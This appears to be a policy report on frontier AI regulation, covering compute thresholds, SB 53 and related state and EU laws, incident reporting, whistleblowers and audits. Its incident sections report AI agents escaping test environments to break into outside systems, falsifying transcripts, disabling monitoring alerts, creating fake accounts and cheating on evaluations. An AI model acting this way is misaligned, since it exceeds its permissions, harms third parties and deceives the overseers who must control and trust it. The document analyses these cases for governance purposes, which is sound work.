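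Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and they note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. They add that smokers can reduce their own risk by quitting, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. The public would also have lost very little if cigarettes had been overregulated, but it would lose more from overregulating AI, which may help to cure diseases.

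The report's climate case is closer to AI in one way, because the worst harm lay in the future. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. But independent scientists could model the same physical system, with similar results. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of what the next generation of AI will do.

### A disclosure rule and a licence compared

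Suppose a country has five frontier developers that each release one model a year. A disclosure rule requires them to publish test results and report incidents, which costs each company $2 million a year. A licensing rule requires each model to wait three months for permission, at a cost of $500 million in delayed benefits. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Disclosure cuts its probability by a tenth, and licensing cuts it by half. Nobody knows the real figures, so these only illustrate how to compare the two rules.

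| | Disclosure rule | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost if the risk proves small (0.1% chance of catastrophe a year) | $10 million in compliance and $90 million in expected damage | $2.5 billion in delay and $50 million in expected damage |
| Yearly cost if the risk proves large (10% a year) | $10 million in compliance and $9 billion in expected damage | $2.5 billion in delay and $5 billion in expected damage |
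| Ease of reversal | Fairly easy to repeal, but published secrets stay public and a weak rule may block a stronger one | Harder to repeal, because the licensing agency and established companies may defend it |

With no rule at all, the expected damage would be $100 million a year in the small-risk case and $10 billion in the large-risk case. Disclosure pays for itself once the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.1%, while the licence becomes the better choice only above about 6%. A government can therefore justify disclosure on much weaker evidence than a licence. But these thresholds depend heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If it would cost $1 trillion, the licence is better from about 0.6%, and someone who thinks extinction is possible would set the threshold even lower.

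Ease of reversal is also less one-sided than the table suggests. In 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities, and later lifted the restrictions. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Officials can evidently end a temporary restriction quickly, though a permanent licensing agency would be harder to remove. But nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once a developer has published them, and a disclosure rule leaves the decision to publish with the developer.

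### How the incidents of 2026 change the argument

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes formerly hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns". Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Calling this kind of harm speculative is no longer reasonable. It probably meets even Casado's stricter definition of marginal risk, since OpenAI's agents broke into uninvolved companies on their own initiative in July, which earlier software did not do. The incidents did not involve biological weapons or a lasting loss of control, so the evidence for those dangers is still mostly indirect.

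It is harder to judge whether evidence arrives in time. Supporters of waiting can fairly say that it did here, because the attacks caused limited damage and gave legislators real cases to study. But the evidence came from attacks on real companies, and much of the detail about the largest attack is public only because OpenAI let outside investigators examine its records. Legislators would have had no more warning if the first serious incident had been far worse.

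The incidents don't test the premise that rules are costly and hard to reverse. Evidence on that has to come from laws in operation, and Ziosi and the other writers expect California's experience with SB 53 to inform federal policy. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report that SB 53 drew on, so someone else should probably measure what the law costs.

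## Which developers and models the rules should cover

The comparison of a disclosure rule with a licence used a hypothetical country with five frontier developers, but a real law has to define which developers it covers. Without a threshold, a student who adapts a small model for a dissertation would have to give the state the same kind of safety plan as OpenAI, so anyone who proposes a rule for frontier AI also has to propose one. Other fields use thresholds too, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets.

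Developers should be able to tell before training starts whether a model will meet a threshold. A company that learns only after release that a rule covered its training data may struggle to document that data properly. Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a model meets the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York to warn that if companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may decide that it doesn't. Finally, the threshold should measure something that tracks the risk legislators want to reduce. No available measure does well on all three criteria.

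| Measure | When a developer knows it | Whether outsiders can check it | How well it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through data-centre operators | Loosely |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | With difficulty | Loosely, and less well as prices change |
| Company revenue | Before training | Easily, if the accounts are public | Poorly |
| Number of users | After release | Partly, but hardly at all for downloaded models | Well for harms from wide use, poorly for others |
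| Measured capability | After training | Yes, with access to the model | Most directly, if the tests are good |

### The candidates

Most existing rules use training compute to decide which models to cover. Developers budget for it in advance, and data centre operators can see roughly how much a customer has used. The Gladstone plan also sorted models into tiers by training compute, though its figures were only examples. But compute is only loosely linked to risk. Models that handle images or sound use very different amounts of compute from those that handle text, better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, and the measure doesn't reflect how widely people use the finished model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely.

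A threshold based on training cost, such as the $100 million used in the vetoed SB 1047, covers different models as computing prices change. If 10^18 operations cost $1, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price then halves, the same run costs $50 million and falls below the threshold.

The EU already places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users a month. A user threshold suits harms that grow with use, such as a biased hiring tool that thousands of employers rely on. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test.

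Capability is the most direct measure of danger, but legislators would have to choose which test to trust. A threshold based on the virology questions would have covered o3, which answered them very well, while one based on how much AI helped beginners in the laboratory trial might have covered no models. A capability threshold also gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly.

### The figures in the current laws

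Legislators have mostly combined measures. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and, for its heavier duties, adds one of $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million during drafting.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power. An amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the compute threshold,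 and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms the revenue threshold.

| | Model threshold | Company threshold for heavier duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | From January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
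| EU | Over 10^25 operations, as a presumption | None | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but it doesn't settle whether a model is covered. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes a model above 10^25 operations matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The American state laws contain neither procedure, so a developer there can determine whether a model is covered from the number of operations alone.

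### Counting the operations

The compute used to train a language model, measured in operations, is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count in the formula.

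Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is just under the Californian threshold. With 450 billion active parameters, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The total reaches the threshold at about 417 billion parameters, though a model with 420 billion is unlikely to be noticeably more dangerous than one with 410 billion. With the same amount of training data, the EU's presumption applies from only about 42 billion. The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing tokens with one another across a long text, so a developer whose estimate is 4% below the threshold can't be sure it is exempt.

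Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) provide for both an architecture-based count, like this one, and a hardware-based count, which multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and the time they run. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 in about 97 days. A data-centre operator could make that estimate without seeing the model.

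### Five hard cases

Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, under 3% of California's threshold, however capable the larger model is. None of the three states' texts mentions distillation, though New York's bill originally did. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a clause that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has no such clause. A prosecutor could argue that the computation the larger model used to produce the training data belongs in the total, but the statutes mention only the original training run and later modifications. In the EU, the Commission could designate the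 small model if it proved capable enough.

Heavy reinforcement learning is easier to deal with because all three states count it. In this stage, which follows the initial training, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used another 5% of the initial training compute on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.008 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The simple formula is less reliable here because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, many of which fail. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include failed attempts, though a developer near the threshold might dispute that.

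Coverage depends on who does the extra training. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that makes small adjustments to someone else's frontier model probably isn't one. The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to Freshfields, if the original figure is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

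The rules differ on how they treat a very capable model that its developer never releases. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. If the company is large, its safety framework must cover internal use. The transparency report is due only when the company makes a new model available to others. The EU's rules depend mainly on whether a provider has placed the model on the market, which can include internal use that is essential to a service for customers. A model that stays in a research laboratory may therefore fall outside the EU's rules but still be covered by a safety framework under SB 53. New York's act applies only if the model is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state.

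A rich company with a weak model usually has no duties under the state laws. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that trains a model with 10^24 operations isn't a frontier developer. If it used 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model, it would have the full set of duties, and California has no exemption for showing that the model is harmless. A start-up with an excellent model and $400 million in revenue would have lighter duties, and the civil penalties in SB 53 and the New York act apply only to large developers. Companies under common control count their revenue together, so a rich parent can't stay below the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

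Finally, a foreign company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download. No clause in SB 53 limits it to Californian companies, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's note, concludes that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be harder. The EU treats the foreign company as a provider if it makes the model available there, including by download, and the usual exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. The original developer can avoid responsibility for what others build on the model by expressly excluding the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. All this assumes that the model is above the compute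 threshold, and DeepSeek's R1, at a few per cent of 10^26 operations, would be below even the EU's lower one.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Several of these difficulties come from treating the model as the thing to regulate. Developers continually update their models, distil them and combine several in one product, so lawyers can argue about where one model ends and the next begins. A rule based on the developer's accounts for the previous year would leave less room for dispute.

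Many failures also come from how a company operates. OpenAI made mistakes in setting up its July test, for example, and better practice would have helped whichever model was running. Good security likewise protects every model a company holds, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. And if a new training method reduced the computing power that frontier models need, a compute threshold would miss them, but a company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI research would probably still be at the frontier.

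Bommasani and colleagues call generic company thresholds, such as headcount or revenue, "generally undesirable". DeepSeek showed that a fairly small company can build an influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. A revenue threshold on its own would also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

These objections are strong against thresholds based on headcount or revenue, but weaker against one based on AI research spending, which would count a retailer's AI budget and ignore its sales. Outsiders would find that spending harder to check because companies often don't publish it, and a company near the threshold could book its engineers' salaries to another department. The rules would still miss a small company that achieved a lot on a modest budget. A company threshold also can't determine when a particular model needs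 testing.

SB 53 already combines rules for companies with rules for individual models. A large developer writes one framework for all its frontier models, but each new release needs its own transparency report. The act also uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Under the California report, such a test is acceptable where the aim is to spare small firms. The division between company and model duties seems sensible, but the act covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A rich developer whose smaller models had dangerous abilities would have none of the act's duties, even those that concern the company as a whole.

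### Keeping thresholds up to date

Developers use more computing power each year, so a fixed compute threshold gradually covers models that are well behind the frontier. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold.

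Legislators should therefore raise the figure over time if they want to follow the leading companies, and lower it or switch to measured capability if they want to catch any model that could help with a biological weapon.

To keep up with the frontier, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer, much as Bommasani and colleagues advised. Only the legislature can change the figures in the definitions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from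 smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. New York's regulator will recommend updates from 2028.

The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and must do so when technological developments make it necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the existing threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

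## Duties to disclose: safety plans, incidents and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require the few developers above these thresholds to tell the public or the state how they manage severe risks. Developers choose most of the methods themselves and don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Disclosure has spread further in American state law than any other recommendation in the expert reports, and the New York and Illinois laws follow California's closely.

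### The duties in SB 53

Under the statute, in AGORA's text, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
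- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

The company must review the framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could weaken a safeguard weeks before explaining why.

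Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Small developers only have to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. All of this can go in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. A company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years.

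A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

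A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident qualifies as critical only if it involves death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that raises the risk of catastrophe by deceiving its developer outside a test of this behaviour. The death or injury must result from loss of control of the model or from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

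The report can be very short. It needs to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

### New York and Illinois

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's and can start earlier. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Each large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

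Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the duty to summarise internal risks, and BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the whistleblower rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
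|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Within 72 hours |
| Most urgent incidents | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | Regularly |
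| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, for staff who work on incident risk | None | Yes, partly through the state's general whistleblower law |

### An agent breaks into an outside database

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. An agent escapes from the test environment, breaks into a hotel chain's booking database and copies a million records. Staff stop it the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $3 million.

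The agent took the hotel's data but didn't touch the model's weights, nobody was injured, and $3 million is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so the only remaining ground for a report is deception. That ground covers only deception of the model's own developer, so tricking the hotel's login page doesn't count. A test of hacking skill is probably not "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, so the exemption for tests is unlikely to apply. But the episode must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent found a hole in the test environment and left accurate logs, the developer probably has nothing to report in California. If it falsified the logs to hide what it was doing, the case is arguable and depends mostly on how a court interprets the risk condition.

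The answer is the same in New York, because its act defines a critical safety incident in the same words. The 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet that definition.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised this question in practice. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. They thought the condition about increased risk was the hardest to meet, since the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. They were also unsure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found small falsifications in some of the agents' transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. An unsupervised cyberattack is also one of the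 types of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The argument that OpenAI had to report the attack is therefore stronger than in July, but still uncertain. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, treats the attack as outside California's act and reports that the act's sponsor, Scott Wiener, sees the narrower law as a mistake.

Oddly, the deception clause wouldn't cover the fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 created in the British government's test, however blatant they were, because they deceived an outsider. The clause is a much better fit for an episode that affected nobody outside the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated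 Press, 2026). Even in that case, the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or reveal a security failure. Their best argument is that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the information a report is supposed to provide.

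A much wider definition could bring the agency more reports than it can handle. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a separate report on each attempt would be unnecessary. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and a regulator that can adjust the list of reportable incidents as some become familiar. California's office is poorly placed to adjust the list, because the only incident regulations SB 53 expressly lets it adopt are those recognising equivalent federal rules.

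### An employee warns an outside evaluator

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who discovers a danger in another team's work may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still covers reports that a company has violated SB 53.

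A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The employee must also tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

If a safety researcher finds that a model gives expert help with a nerve agent and emails the results to an outside evaluator, SB 53 doesn't protect the email. The researcher and the danger probably both qualify, but an outside evaluator isn't on the law's list of recipients for protected reports, even if the company hired the evaluator to look for such dangers. The law would protect the same email if it went to the attorney general.

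If the researcher wrote to both and was then dismissed, a court would have to consider the two emails separately. The researcher would first have to show that the protected email probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for a legitimate reason, and it might cite the email to the evaluator as that reason.

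New York's act has no whistleblower section, so a researcher who reports a violation would depend on other employment law for protection. Illinois forbids retaliation against people who disclose violations of its act in good faith, according to BillTrack50.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, but it gave no more specific reason. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

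The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

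Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Sharing that information could be a real security matter, but an investigator of a break-in might also need it.

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Judging by the reported disclosures, the people dismissed probably weren't whistleblowers in the legal sense. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on social media that California law protects disclosures to government or within the company, and that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He added that this didn't make the dismissals right.

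Bullock also thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. An employee can already go to the attorney general, and a company has a legitimate interest in controlling where its secrets go. But a state lawyer may not be able to judge whether a test result is alarming, while an outside evaluator often can. A narrower rule could protect disclosures to evaluators the developer has engaged, about what they were engaged to evaluate. It would not protect an employee who gave documents to a rival or a journalist. By Korbak's account, he might have qualified, but it is impossible to tell from OpenAI's.

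### Compliance since January 2026

Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework and release reports. Most other records are closed to the public, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymised incident summaries until January 2027, so there is no official public count of incidents for the law's first year.

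Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from companies' own announcements and from outside researchers, sometimes after a long delay. Nolan reports that OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity".

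California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July.

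The gap between 80 and 27 doesn't show that OpenAI broke SB 53, because many of the other incidents may not have been reportable under the definition above. Bonta's case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which cover a much wider range of conduct than SB 53. Under the competition law the state can seek $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 proven violations would match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

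### Framework detail, triage and internal use

Carnegie's November 2026 report, by Ziosi and others, calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. According to the report, early choices about how detailed frameworks are and how officials triage incident information will shape the law for years. The report also urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports.

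Detail matters because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A cautious company lawyer will therefore prefer a vague promise, such as to "test for biological risks at appropriate times", which is almost impossible to break. A promise to run five named tests before every release, and to hold back any model that passes four of them, is easy to check and easy to break. Guidance on the minimum level of detail would reduce the advantage of being vague. New York's act goes slightly further than California's by requiring the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", though someone will still have to decide how much detail that requires.

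Triage is difficult when a report contains only a date and a short statement. An official who received 80 of them couldn't tell which to investigate first. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would help:

- How hard was the test environment to escape from?
- What instructions and incentives did the model have?
- How long did the company take to notice the breach and stop it?
- Had similar incidents already given a warning?
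- Is any harm still going on?

They would give officials investigative powers to get the answers. To avoid distracting staff in an emergency, a company could send a simple notice first and a full report after dealing with the incident.

Their commentary also argues for more disclosure about internal deployment. Developers will probably be the first to use their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. One of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so it had no SB 53 transparency report. If companies use such models to speed up their research, outsiders could fall further behind in understanding what the technology can do. Carnegie's report likewise asks California to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Much of that would happen before any release.

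The confidential summaries only partly solve this. SB 53 requires a company to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can reward companies for assessing less, because a company with few assessments has little to report. The framework requirement limits this somewhat, since a company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks and then follow that description.

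The summaries also may not reach the people who could use them. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but leaves internal-use summaries off that list. New York's office may forward them to other government bodies. A description of an unreleased model's dangerous abilities would interest thieves and rivals, and a company that expected leaks would write blander summaries. These are good reasons not to publish the summaries, but they are a weak argument against sharing them with federal security officials.

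### Companies that set their own test

A company can comply with all of these duties and still be reckless. According to California State Assembly staff, the July 2025 draft did not prescribe particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. The enacted law lists more topics, but the company still chooses the thresholds. It could publish a framework with a threshold so high that none of its models reaches it, then release any model it wants.

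Supporters reply that a published framework is legally binding, as METR's guide to the new laws, *Frontier AI regulations*, explains. Outsiders can also compare companies' thresholds and embarrass the company with the laxest ones. Disclosure eases the evidence dilemma too, because it helps legislators write better standards later.

This is a good but partial answer to the objection that disclosure is worthless. The maximum fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a much smaller share for the biggest companies. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can rewrite it, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from releasing a model it has openly described as dangerous if the company's framework allows the release.

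In August 2026 even OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

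## Outside testing, audits and liability

Under the disclosure laws, a developer writes its own safety plan, runs its own tests and reports its own results. Most expert reports recommend outside checks, because a company benefits from a favourable result and can't publish everything outsiders would need to judge for themselves. Some test results would help an attacker, and details of training would help a competitor. An outside expert can read that material in confidence and publish a conclusion. Developers accept this argument too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

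### Tests, audits and reviews

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs. One is testing a model, which means giving it tasks and measuring what it does. Outsiders can sometimes do this without the developer's help. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a page that lists work by the evaluator METR, marks METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had "no company involvement". For an unreleased model, the developer has to provide access.

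An auditor of a company examines how it operates, including who can copy the model's weights, how staff use models and who can stop a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came close to such an audit. It was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

A reviewer of a written risk case checks whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its models are safe enough. The reviewer might not run any tests.

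Each method misses things that another would find. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters were not running on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A tester who tried the public product would probably have found the filters working. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have found the gap. A reviewer would have learned of it only after Anthropic had noticed it and written it down, as it did in August.

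### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such checks. Not all of its 48 authors endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that could do this work, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

One proposed definition of an audit requires rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments of AI to date would not meet this definition because the assessors worked from public information and products.

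An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This scope is much wider than the catastrophic risks in SB 53. The audit would also cover the whole company, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

Audits vary in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

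| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements; a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
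| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy its model's weights without a colleague's approval. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the written policy and ask the security team about it. At the second level, the auditor would want to see the access logs and interview engineers. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had doctored the logs, which is a much harder technical problem.

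Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. This can include access to a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read documents on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that no outsider may see, though the auditor would then depend on the summary being accurate.

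Each audit finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions no longer held. Developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, so a conclusion from March may be wrong by April. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things like safety culture, return after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

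### The missing standard

AI auditors have no established standards comparable to the accounting rules that financial auditors use. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing against the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. But company policies can be lax, SB 53 mostly defers to them, and industry best practice is whatever a handful of competitors currently do.
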